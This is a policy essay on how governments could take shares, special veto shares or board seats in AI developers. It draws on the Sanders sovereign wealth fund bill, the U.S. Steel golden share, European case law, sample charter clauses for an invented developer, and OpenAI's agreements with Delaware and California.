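Congress can require by law that a company give the government rights that a president would have to negotiate for. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would make large AI companies pay a tax in their own shares, leaving the government with half of every class of shares in each company. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

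To give the government a stake, the company must issue new shares. If it has N shares and issues n more to the government, the government owns n/(N + n) of the company, so a half stake requires doubling the number of shares. A company with 100 shares must therefore create another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, and an investor who owned 10% is left with 5%. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to issue a matching number to the government. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI, so Google would have to break itself up.

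An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the votes. The president would appoint its seven members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit.

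With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder proposal that needs a majority, including a sale of the company, but it could not pass one alone. It could not use those votes to block the release of a dangerous model, because shareholders do not vote on releases. Managers might not bring releases to the board either, so the government's directors would first have to make releases a board decision, and an evenly divided board might then deadlock.

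American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, objects that one owner would have directors on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' behaviour in the market, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals. The ban could also be too broad, because a company could argue that it forbids a common standard of safety testing, which is one of the better reasons for a government to own part of every developer.

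Courts would probably have to decide whether a tax of half a company's shares is a tax or a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The financial promises are also uncertain. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit.

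BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action since it went to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). But the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again, and the president could veto it. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*).

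### OpenAI's 5%

Lichtenberg writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately pitched a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his plan. In the version that became public in July 2026, OpenAI would give the government 5% of its shares, and other leading developers would contribute similar stakes to a public fund. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $43 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Accounts of the idea mention no board seats or vetoes.

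Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks about OpenAI giving shares to the government as very preliminary. OpenAI made the offer while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and one OpenAI investor called it a "political move" to win favour. Even if the shares were a gift, the government would probably need an act of Congress to hold them, since OpenAI has no CHIPS grant to convert into shares. According to American Action Forum's *AI*, such an act would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for investing, selling and spending.

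In late November, Mint still described the 5% stake as something Altman had discussed, and President Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The Business Times reported in December that he had raised the idea privately but not with Nvidia. Nvidia has no comparable grant either, so it is unclear how the government would acquire a stake.

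### Owning and regulating the same company

A government that owns shares in a company gains when their price rises and loses when it falls, even if good regulation caused the fall. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that public ownership would tempt the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI whether or not a particular use was wise. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They expect that if a public fund owned half of Nvidia, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They would prefer the government to tax data centres' energy use and fund publicly run AI models.

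If a regulator refused a release and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, from $852 billion to about $767 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $4.3 billion and one with 50% would lose $43 billion. Neither loss would necessarily decide the matter, but the second is large enough that a finance minister might press the regulator to reconsider. Scenarica argues that banks pose less of a problem because their regulator and their owner both want them to stay solvent. An AI developer's regulator, by contrast, may have to delay a product that investors are waiting for.

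Sanders and Schneier's main evidence is Norway, whose public fund owns substantial stakes in oil companies. They say these stakes have not made the companies greener and that dependence on oil has held back Norway's climate policy. But Norway also taxes oil production heavily, and a government can come to depend on tax revenue as easily as on dividends. The American government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a 5% stake would add only modestly to its financial interest in any profitable developer. Their objection is therefore stronger against the senator's 50% than against OpenAI's 5%. Unlike a general tax, shares can also give the government a reason to favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors.

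R Street objects that governments with shares put politics ahead of business. When production problems delayed Airbus's A380 airliner by more than two years in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. R Street also argues that state backing let Deutsche Telekom protect its old copper network while broadband in Germany fell behind. The Airbus case is good evidence of interference, although the company still became a serious competitor to Boeing. The Deutsche Telekom case is weaker evidence, since privately owned telephone companies have protected old networks too.

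Defenders of public stakes reply that a separate fund with limited votes would reduce both dangers. *America Incorporated* (2025), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, recommends a dedicated fund with professional oversight in place of one-off deals. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* records that several former Biden officials have proposed similar funds. The fund's managers would answer to a board rather than to the minister who regulates AI, so the regulator would have less reason to protect the share price. If the fund had few or no votes, politicians would also have less power to save a factory or choose a chief executive. Universal Asset Owners' *When the State Joins the Cap Table* suggests further safeguards, such as conflict-of-interest procedures and exit rules agreed in advance, but concedes that they do not remove the political trade-off. The fund's profits would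 still reach the public budget, so the ministers who spend them would still want the shares to rise.

Such a fund would give up most of the oversight that Senator Sanders wants. Without board seats it would not see a developer's plans before the public did, and without free votes it could not oppose a sale. It would have no say in a dangerous release or a transfer of model weights. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* reports separate proposals for non-voting shares to distribute AI profits and for special shares that carry a veto when public safety is at risk. A government could ask for both, but it would do best to ask for the veto and for its evaluators' access before it accepts the non-voting shares, while the developer still wants something from it.

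## Writing a special share

A government that has bargained for a special share must write down what it covers and how it works. The best recent model is the American government's Class G share in U.S. Steel, from June 2025. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, believe it is the first perpetual golden share that CFIUS has required of a buyer. The national security agreement behind the share had not been published when PublicSource covered the deal, but the company filed its new charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the charter article that lists the government's rights.

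### The holder

Special shares usually belong to an office, such as a minister's, but U.S. Steel's charter names a person. While Donald J. Trump is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the security agreement. PublicSource noted that the wording is specific to Trump, although the White House said that the share belongs to "whoever the president is".

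Techdirt regards this arrangement as one politician's personal capture of a company. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global (2025) that the president's direct role is unique but arguably doesn't matter, because the CFIUS agencies report to the president anyway. Heifetz is probably right that the president would prevail in a dispute within the government. But the procedure still differs, because the company now needs only the president's signature, while under the next president it will need two departments to agree.

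*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), dated 20 November 2025, designates William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the share's powers for as long as he works for the government, unless the president decides otherwise. The charter disqualifies some people from this role, including anyone acting for Ancora, an investment firm that had called for the replacement of U.S. Steel's management earlier that year. An AI developer would want a similar rule against people with ties to its competitors, because the designee would see its plans before anyone else did.

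### Ten reserved decisions

The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* identifies the text filed in June 2025 as the fifth version of the charter. Trump's letter in November cites a sixth. Under the June version, U.S. Steel needs consent to do any of the following:

- amend or waive any part of its charter, except as the security agreement provides
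- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or re-register outside the United States
- reduce, waive or delay the investments that it promised
- close, idle or sell the Granite City steelworks before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or because of events beyond its control
- depart from the two departments' recommendations on trade cases
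- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers
- sell steel on the spot market at an average price below 85% of a market index over any six months
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from loans on commercial terms and research funding in Japan
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030
- make material changes to its sources of raw materials and steel in the United States, unless it intends them to benefit the company, its operations or its customers

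The price rule is the easiest to check, because an auditor could quickly settle any dispute from the company's invoices. S&P Global put the price of hot-rolled steel at $865 a ton on 25 June 2025. If the index averaged that for six months, the lowest average price U.S. Steel could charge without consent would be 0.85 × 865, or about $735. But the rule may not matter much, because spot sales were only 24% of the company's flat-rolled sales in 2024 and 44% of sales from its newer mini mills. Ali Oktay, an analyst at S&P Global, thought existing contracts already made very low prices unlikely.

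The rule on sources of supply is much looser. Managers intend nearly every change to benefit the company, so they could almost always claim the exception.

The list also has gaps. The companies' announcement of the deal, which Cooley and colleagues quote, includes a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. None of the charter's ten items covers this directly, so the veto must rest on the rule about closures or on the unpublished agreement. The list doesn't stop Nippon from selling U.S. Steel itself either, which would be a serious omission in an AI developer's charter. CFIUS could review a sale to another foreign company, but not to an American one.

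### Granite City

The government first relied on the share three months after the deal closed. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City Works in Illinois that the plant would close in November but that it would keep paying them (AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025)). About 800 members of the United Steelworkers (USW) worked there. USW (2025) wrote in a letter about the plant that the union's sites had clearly never been Nippon's priority.

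Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned David Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive, that the administration would not allow the closure. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply Granite City with steel slabs "indefinitely". On 22 September the White House confirmed that it had intervened and said Lutnick had told the company the president would use his golden share (Transport Topics).

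Accounts differ on whether this was a veto. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the *Harvard Law Review* comment that defends the share, treats it as one. Burritt denied it in January 2026, in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the company had just restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel, but acknowledged that it would need approval to close a plant in future. The accounts are consistent if the government threatened a veto and the company backed down before anyone signed a refusal.

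The Council on Foreign Relations dismissed the golden share as one of the deal's "optical magic beans", meant to make a takeover look like a partnership. Granite City is evidence against this view, since U.S. Steel dropped a plan it had already announced to its workers. But the company had other reasons to please the administration. Burritt called the president's tariffs a "game changer" for the company, and a government that sets tariffs can put pressure on a steelmaker without owning any share in it.

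No formal veto has become public in 2026. In April Burritt said the share had not changed the company's strategy (Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026)). In June a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share over the past year, directly or indirectly, and he answered "A little bit". He explained that the company has to weigh cost savings against the government's aims, and that officials talk to managers who are thinking about cuts, an approach he called "noses in, fingers out" (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He also praised Burritt's ability to settle a problem in a 30-second conversation with the president.

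Influence of this kind is quick and takes little effort, but it leaves no document for a court, a competitor or a later government to examine. If an AI developer changed a model after such a conversation, outsiders might never know what officials had asked for.

By September 2026 the share had become an issue in wage talks. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), which republishes a Bloomberg Law report, describes the security agreement as a complication for both U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs in their negotiations over new contracts with the union. The share gives U.S. Steel's workers an advantage because the company needs consent to close a plant or cut base salaries, so it cannot easily threaten to do either. A politician who can stop a closure is held responsible if it goes ahead, and Noah (2026) wrote in *How Steelworkers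 Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share put Trump in a bind.

A veto that keeps plants open can also make them harder to modernise. The Congressional Research Service noted that Nippon's plans to maintain or restart equipment at older mills could affect U.S. Steel's ability to adopt new methods there. A rule that tied an AI developer to particular data centres would carry a similar risk, since their chips go out of date within a few years.

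### Notice, answers and breach

The charter article sets no notice period and no deadline for the government's answer, though the unpublished agreement may set both. Without a notice period, a company can wait until the last moment to tell the government of its plans. The lack of one did little harm at Granite City, where the closure was two months away, but a developer can release a model on the day it decides to.

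The lack of a deadline favours the government. U.S. Steel needs written consent, so the president can block a plan by never replying, without giving a reason. A steelmaker can usually wait a few months, but a developer whose competitors release new models every few weeks may drop its plan or change it to fit what it thinks the government wants.

If the company acts without consent, the charter makes the act void from the beginning. This works against decisions that need legal recognition, such as a merger or a change of name, but is less useful against physical acts. A court can declare the closure of a steelworks void, but someone still has to relight the furnace. If a developer hands over model weights without consent, a court can cancel the contract, but the recipient may still have a working copy.

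Start-ups often give investors vetoes like those in a special share. In one charter on CapEdge, a database of company filings, a company promises its Series C investors, in nearly the same words, not to take certain decisions without their consent. A government that wants a special share in an AI developer can therefore ask for a type of clause that the company's lawyers already know.

### Why the share belongs in the charter

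A government could write the same vetoes into an ordinary contract with the company. In Delaware, where U.S. Steel is incorporated, this was risky until recently. Laster, a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, dealt with several companies whose founders or investors had obtained extensive powers by contract before the company went public. Only the statute or the charter can limit the board's authority, so a contract could not take away a large part of it. In one such case, a Delaware court struck down a founder's right to approve major transactions in advance, but accepted that a similar term could well be valid in a commercial agreement.

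Delaware amended its law in 2024 to let a company grant veto rights in an agreement with its shareholders, provided that the rights do not override the charter or the state's corporation law (*2024 DGCL Amendments*). Such an agreement is still the weaker choice, because the owners might later amend the charter in a way that conflicts with it.

Owners can also try to remove a clause from the charter by setting up an empty company with an ordinary charter and merging the old company into it, so that the old charter disappears. U.S. Steel's charter prevents this by requiring consent for any reserved decision that the company takes "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise".

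According to the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell or transfer its share, which has no economic value. This prevents a competitor or hostile investor from acquiring the veto and removes any temptation for a government short of money to sell the share.

Many of the share's protections expire, although Lutnick called it "perpetual". The company will be free to close Granite City from June 2027, to cut base salaries from June 2030 and to close its other plants from June 2035. After that, the government will still be able to veto changes to the company's name and headquarters but not the closure of a steelworks, unless the two sides agree on new terms. The union recognised this weakness early, arguing in its letter that real job security comes from investment, since a company can let a plant decline until the protection expires. The promised $11 billion of investment is meant to prevent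 such decline, and the share lets the government refuse any reduction in that sum.

### Three British defence companies

Britain's special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems rely on fixed rules. BAE's articles of association bar any foreign person, or foreign persons acting together, from holding more than 15% of the votes. They also require most directors and the chief executive to be British. Rolls-Royce has similar limits on foreign shareholdings and directors' nationality, and rules on selling large parts of the business. Neither company may change these articles without the government's consent. The government rarely has to make a decision, because investors know the limits before they buy.

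The share in QinetiQ, a defence research company that grew out of the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories, gives the ministry more discretion. The ministry can veto a transaction that would lead to ownership or influence contrary to Britain's defence or security interests. It can also veto one that would undermine the rules against conflicts of interest, which matter because QinetiQ both advises the ministry and sells to it. The company also needs consent to dispose of listed strategic assets, mostly research and testing facilities, which the ministry may buy in some circumstances. QinetiQ is the closest of the three to an AI developer, because much of its value lies in research that a buyer could take elsewhere.

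There is no well-known case of a formal veto under any of the three shares. The closest case was in 2012, when BAE planned to merge with EADS, the European company now called Airbus. British ministers warned that they would use the special share unless France and Germany accepted limits on their influence over the merged company. The companies abandoned the merger in October because the governments could not agree, and Germany's opposition seems to have mattered most. As at Granite City, the share gave the government a believable threat, but the effect of that threat is hard to separate from other causes.

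### What the European court required

The European Court of Justice has examined special shares more closely than any other court. It reasons that a veto or a cap on shareholdings can discourage investment, even if it treats foreigners and nationals alike. A state that wants to keep such a restriction must show that the restriction serves a legitimate public interest and goes no further than necessary. If applying it depends on an official's decision, investors must be able to learn the criteria in advance and challenge the decision in court.

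Belgium's shares in its gas companies met this test in 2002, but France's rights in Elf Aquitaine failed it. According to ECGI, the court later also rejected broad, indefinite and discretionary vetoes in Portugal and Italy.

Britain lost its case over BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports. BAA's articles stopped anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes and required the government's consent for the sale of certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary company-law terms that investors accepted when they bought shares. It did not offer a public-interest defence. The court replied that the state had created the terms when it privatised the company. According to ECGI's summary, the court found that the special share deterred investors without adequate justification. A government must therefore justify its veto even when the veto is written into a company's articles.

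Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that states can create special rights by legislation or through a company's charter, and that Germany's Volkswagen law in effect gave one carmaker its own company law. The law capped every shareholder's votes at 20% and required a majority of more than 80% for important decisions, so the state of Lower Saxony, which owned about 20%, could block them. The federal and state governments could also each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany said that the law protected workers and small shareholders, but in 2007 the court found that Germany had not shown why they needed these particular measures.

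Germany then repealed the cap and the right to appoint board members but kept the 80% rule. The European Commission sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled that Germany had complied with the first judgment. Lower Saxony kept its power to block decisions, which shows that a state can lose such a case and give up rather little.

Under these judgments, a special share should list precise grounds for refusal, set short deadlines, require written reasons and allow a court to review the decision. The article that lists U.S. Steel's reserved decisions does none of this, so the share would probably have been struck down in Europe. American law adds little protection, because a court cannot review the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. A company can challenge the terms of a security agreement, but the *Harvard Law Review* comment predicts that such a challenge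 would fail.

### Do investors pay less?

*Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2009) studied 141 privatised companies in wealthy countries between 1996 and 2000 and found no clear evidence that continued government control reduced their market value. At the end of that period, governments still controlled 88 of the companies (62.4%) through shareholdings or special powers. Common-law countries such as Britain tended to use golden shares, while civil-law countries such as France and Italy tended to keep large stakes.

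This is reassuring but only partly relevant to AI. The study counts both golden shares and large shareholdings as control, and a state that owns much of a company loses money when it interferes badly. Many of the companies were also utilities and telephone networks with steady incomes, whereas an AI developer relies more on new investors. If it sells $20 billion of new shares and investors pay 5% less because of the veto, it raises $1 billion less.

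### A share for an invented AI developer

Suppose that Larkspur, an invented AI developer incorporated in Delaware, agrees to give the American government a special share. The clauses below cover Larkspur's sale, a move abroad, the transfer of model weights and the release of a dangerous model. A licence would suit the last two better, but the United States does not license frontier AI developers, and a share could fill part of the gap in the meantime. The numbers in the clauses are only suggestions.

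1. Holder. The Secretary of Commerce holds the share for the United States. The Secretary may appoint a deputy to use it, but nobody who has worked for or invested in a competitor of Larkspur in the past three years.

2. Reserved decisions. Larkspur needs the Secretary's written consent to do any of the following:
   - (a) sell the business that develops its models, or let any person or group control more than 25% of its votes (shares above that limit carry no votes until the Secretary consents)
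   - (b) move its headquarters out of the United States, or let the part of its computing capacity located there fall below 80%
   - (c) give anyone outside Larkspur a copy of a frontier model's weights, or store a copy abroad
   - (d) release a frontier model if Larkspur's tests or the government's have found a material risk that it will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident

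3. Notice. Larkspur gives 60 days' notice of a sale or a move, and 20 working days' notice of a transfer of weights or a release. It includes the contract, the plan or the full test results.

4. Answer. The Secretary answers within 30 days on a sale or a move, and within 10 working days on a transfer or a release. The Secretary may extend each period once, by the same length. If no answer comes in time, Larkspur may go ahead, except with a transfer of weights.

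5. Grounds. The Secretary may refuse only to prevent serious danger to national defence or to an essential public service, or harm of the kind described in 2(d). Prices, local jobs and the political content of a model's answers are not grounds for refusal.

6. Reasons and review. A refusal has no effect unless the Secretary gives written reasons, with any secret evidence in a sealed annex. Larkspur may challenge the refusal in court, and the refusal stands until the court rules.

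7. Breach. A decision without consent has no legal effect. Larkspur must also undo it as far as possible, for instance by withdrawing a model or having copies destroyed, and pay the government 5% of its revenue for the previous year.

8. Amendment and transfer. Larkspur may not change these clauses without consent, whether by amendment, merger, conversion or a move to another company. Any successor must issue an identical share. The Secretary may not sell the share or lend it to anyone.

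9. Expiry. The share ends after ten years, or sooner if Larkspur has not trained a frontier model for three years.

Clause 2(d) uses California's definition of a catastrophic risk so that Larkspur would not have to apply two standards. It counts the government's tests as well as the company's, because a developer could otherwise avoid the veto by not looking for danger. Counting the government's tests helps only if evaluators have access to the model, which this share does not give them.

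Clause 4 pushes the government to respond, because the Secretary loses the veto by ignoring a request. The longest possible delay to a release is 20 working days (about four weeks), close to the 30 days of early access in the voluntary federal framework. Transfers of weights are an exception because nobody can reverse them. The exception could hold up ordinary work, such as copying a model to a data centre in Canada, so the Secretary should approve a list of secure sites in advance.

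A charter can limit the veto, as clauses 5 and 6 do, but it cannot give a court power over the federal government. Congress might have to grant that power by statute. American courts also might not enforce the payment in clause 7, because they often reject a fixed sum that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss. Larkspur and the government could put the payment in a separate contract that explains how they arrived at 5%.

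### A loophole and how to close it

Larkspur's lawyers could easily get around clause 2(c) by setting up a wholly owned subsidiary, Larkspur Models. If the subsidiary trained the next model on servers in Texas, Larkspur itself would never hold the weights, and Larkspur Models could later sell a copy to a foreign company.

The clauses bind Larkspur, but Larkspur has not transferred anything. Its subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own charter, which contains no special share. The government could argue that Larkspur acted through the subsidiary, but it would have to prove this in court while the buyer was already running the model. Similarly, the government's special share in U.S. Steel gives it no influence over Nippon's operations abroad, as Cooley and colleagues point out.

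A tenth clause closes the gap:

10. Group companies. In these clauses "Larkspur" includes every entity that it controls. No such entity may train a frontier model or hold its weights until it has put the same clauses in its own charter and issued the same share to the Secretary. Moving weights to an entity that has not done so counts as a transfer under clause 2(c), and so does giving up control of an entity that holds them.

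Larkspur Models would now have to issue a special share before it began training, and would itself need consent to sell a copy of the weights. Larkspur could not avoid this by selling the subsidiary that holds the weights, because giving up control would also need consent. The clause should define weights to include those of any model made by modifying the original. Otherwise, a little extra training would be enough to put the model outside the clause.

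The clause does not cover a sister company owned by Larkspur's shareholders rather than by Larkspur itself. A company's charter does not govern its shareholders' other businesses, so the founders and largest investors would have to promise in a separate contract not to develop frontier models elsewhere. They will resist, since the promise would restrict their business long after they sold their shares in Larkspur. The government could offer to end the restriction two years after a person sells all their shares, when the knowledge they took from Larkspur would be largely out of date.

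## Government directors, safety committees and staffing guarantees

A government with a special share usually learns of a plan once the company is ready to carry it out. A government director can learn of it while managers are still debating it, which is one reason the US government also obtained the right to appoint an independent director at U.S. Steel. A staffing guarantee is a binding promise about who the company employs, how many people it employs, where they work or what they work on. It affects what the company can do long before any decision reaches the board.

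### A seat on the board

In a Delaware company, a government director has the same basic powers as the other directors. She receives the board's papers, speaks and votes at meetings, and can inspect the company's records for purposes related to her role as a director. She cannot block a decision alone, because boards normally decide by majority. The charter can change this by giving her extra votes or requiring a larger majority for some decisions. If it gives her enough votes to defeat a proposal to release a model, she has a veto much like that of a special shareholder.

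Like the directors in Senator Sanders's bill, a government director has no say in a release that managers don't bring to the board. A committee may also decide on a release without her. The charter should therefore state which decisions the full board must make and give her a seat on the committees that prepare them.

A government-appointed director's loyalties are a harder problem, because under Delaware law a director owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, whoever appointed her. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that someone who sits on the boards of two companies owes each undivided loyalty.

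Suppose the Secretary of Commerce appoints a director to the board of Larkspur, the invented AI developer. The director learns from board papers that a new model gives novices useful help with a biological weapon, and that managers want to release it after a quick fix. She can argue and vote against the release, and a careful director might do so for the company's own sake. But the test results are confidential, so she may not be free to show them to the Secretary.

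In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware judge wrote that if everyone understands a director to be an investor's representative, the investor is generally entitled to the same information as the director. But the judge also accepted that once a director and the board are openly opposed, the board can withhold material from her, for instance by forming a committee without her. A government director could therefore lose access just when a disagreement about safety becomes serious. The government should get its right to information in writing and not rely on its director for everything it needs to know.

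A federal criminal statute bars serving officials from working on government matters that affect the finances of an organisation they direct, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. An official who knew enough about AI to be useful on Larkspur's board would probably have to stop working on AI policy that affects Larkspur. A director from outside government avoids this problem but has weaker ties to the government.

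### The Union Pacific and COMSAT

Congress tried government directors as early as the 1860s, when it subsidised the Union Pacific Railroad. An act of 1864 gave the government five directors, put at least one on every committee and required them to answer the interior secretary's questions. These powers did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which the railroad's insiders overpaid a construction company they owned and sold shares in that company cheaply to politicians. One of the government directors, Congressman James Brooks, also profited, and the House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

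The government directors of the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, were more reputable but had less to do. Congress created COMSAT in 1962 as a private, profit-making company to build an international satellite system. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of the first shares and the public bought the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed three more with the Senate's consent. In 1964 President Johnson chose the chairman of General Motors, the head of the country's main trade union federation and the president of the University of California.

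All three had demanding jobs elsewhere. The act gave them no veto and no separate duty to report, and it did not specify whether they should put the public's interests ahead of the company's. Congress relied on the Federal Communications Commission for real control. The commission regulated COMSAT's charges and had to approve new share issues. The attorney general could also sue if the company departed from the purposes of the act.

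Simple arithmetic shows how little three votes out of fifteen may achieve. A proposal needs eight votes, so the president's directors decide the outcome only when five, six or seven of the other twelve support it. If each of the twelve votes yes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

C(12,5)p⁵(1 − p)⁷ + C(12,6)p⁶(1 − p)⁶ + C(12,7)p⁷(1 − p)⁵

where C(12,5) is the number of ways to choose five directors from twelve. With p = 0.5, the three directors would decide 61% of votes. But directors usually support the managers they have chosen, and with p = 0.9 the figure drops to 0.4%, or about one vote in 230. Real directors influence one another, which the formula ignores, and a good government director may change minds before anyone votes. That makes her knowledge and standing more important than her vote.

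### Boards that keep the owner out

American rules for foreign-owned defence contractors solve some of these problems. A company needs a security clearance to handle classified information. If foreigners own or control the company, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, will grant the clearance only when the company shields the classified work from them. For companies under foreign control, the agency mostly uses two kinds of agreement.

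Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps some representatives on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its parent. They and the cleared managers on the board form a permanent government security committee, which supervises classified work and exports of sensitive technology. The parent's representatives cannot join it. BAE Systems, in which Britain holds a special share, runs its American subsidiary under such an agreement.

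A proxy agreement goes further. The parent hands its votes to at least three proxy holders, again cleared American citizens without earlier ties, who sit on the board and run the company almost as if they owned it. The parent still receives the profits, but needs to be asked about only a few matters:

- a sale of the company or a large part of its assets
- a merger or reorganisation
- mortgages and similar claims on its assets or shares
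- dissolution
- a bankruptcy filing

This arrangement is the reverse of a special share, because the owner has the short list of vetoes and government-approved people make all the other decisions.

Both agreements give the directors a specific duty to protect classified information, so they know whose interests come first. The company must also control visits and electronic communication between its staff and the parent's, and report to the agency every year. If it breaks the agreement, it can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

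An AI developer could set up a similar security committee fairly easily. Larkspur, for example, might give a committee of government-approved outside directors control over who can copy its model weights. But the Pentagon designed its agreements to keep secrets from a known outsider, and the directors who serve under them don't have to judge whether the company's own product is safe. The threat of losing classified work would also be weaker against a developer that earns most of its money from the public, because it could survive without that work.

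### China's 1% shares

Chinese state bodies have combined a shareholding, usually about 1%, with a board seat. The Communist Party endorsed "special management shares" for state media companies in 2013, and regulators later promoted them at private internet companies.

The best-known case is a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held important licences for ByteDance's Chinese services. The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, an official who had worked at the internet regulator. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that the director had a say in strategy, mergers and senior executives' pay, and helped supervise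 content.

The other two directors could outvote Wu, but they have strong reason not to, because the regulator can also punish the company through its licences. This makes it hard to tell how much of the regulator's influence comes from the share. The board seat does let the regulator learn of the company's plans earlier and object to them in private.

ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, is a large AI developer, so at least one Chinese developer has a special management share in its corporate group. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has one in a media subsidiary. Neither case shows that a government director supervises the training of models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known specialist developers, had no publicly known special management share as of 2025. State funds have bought stakes in another developer, Zhipu, but these are not special management shares. China also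 has less need for board seats to control what chatbots tell the public, because developers have had to register many public AI services with the regulator since 2023.

### OpenAI's agreements with two states

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

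Neither state appoints a director. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, through a special class of stock called Class N. The company also needs the nonprofit's written consent to sell material assets, change its mission or create other shares that vote on directors. Class N stock is thus close to a special share, except that a private nonprofit holds it and the nonprofit's board may decide to give it up.

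The safety and security committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and agreed to send the contract to California. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives its papers.

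OpenAI also dealt with divided loyalties. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. This rule is clearer than anything in the COMSAT act, although directors still have to decide which questions count as safety questions and what the mission requires.

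The states receive notice of some decisions but have no veto over any of them:

| Decision | Who makes it | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control of the company | The company, with the nonprofit's consent | 21 days |
| Change to the company's mission, or to the nonprofit's right to appoint directors | The company, with the nonprofit's consent | 21 days |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | OpenAI, with the nonprofit's consent | 21 days |
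| Material change to the safety committee's authority | The nonprofit | In advance, with no fixed period |
| Halting a release | The safety committee | None |
| Releasing a model | The company, unless the committee halts it | None |

The 21-day period does not begin until California has all the material facts. Its attorney general may then hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and has time to ask a court to intervene. OpenAI's senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware's terms are similar. Its attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

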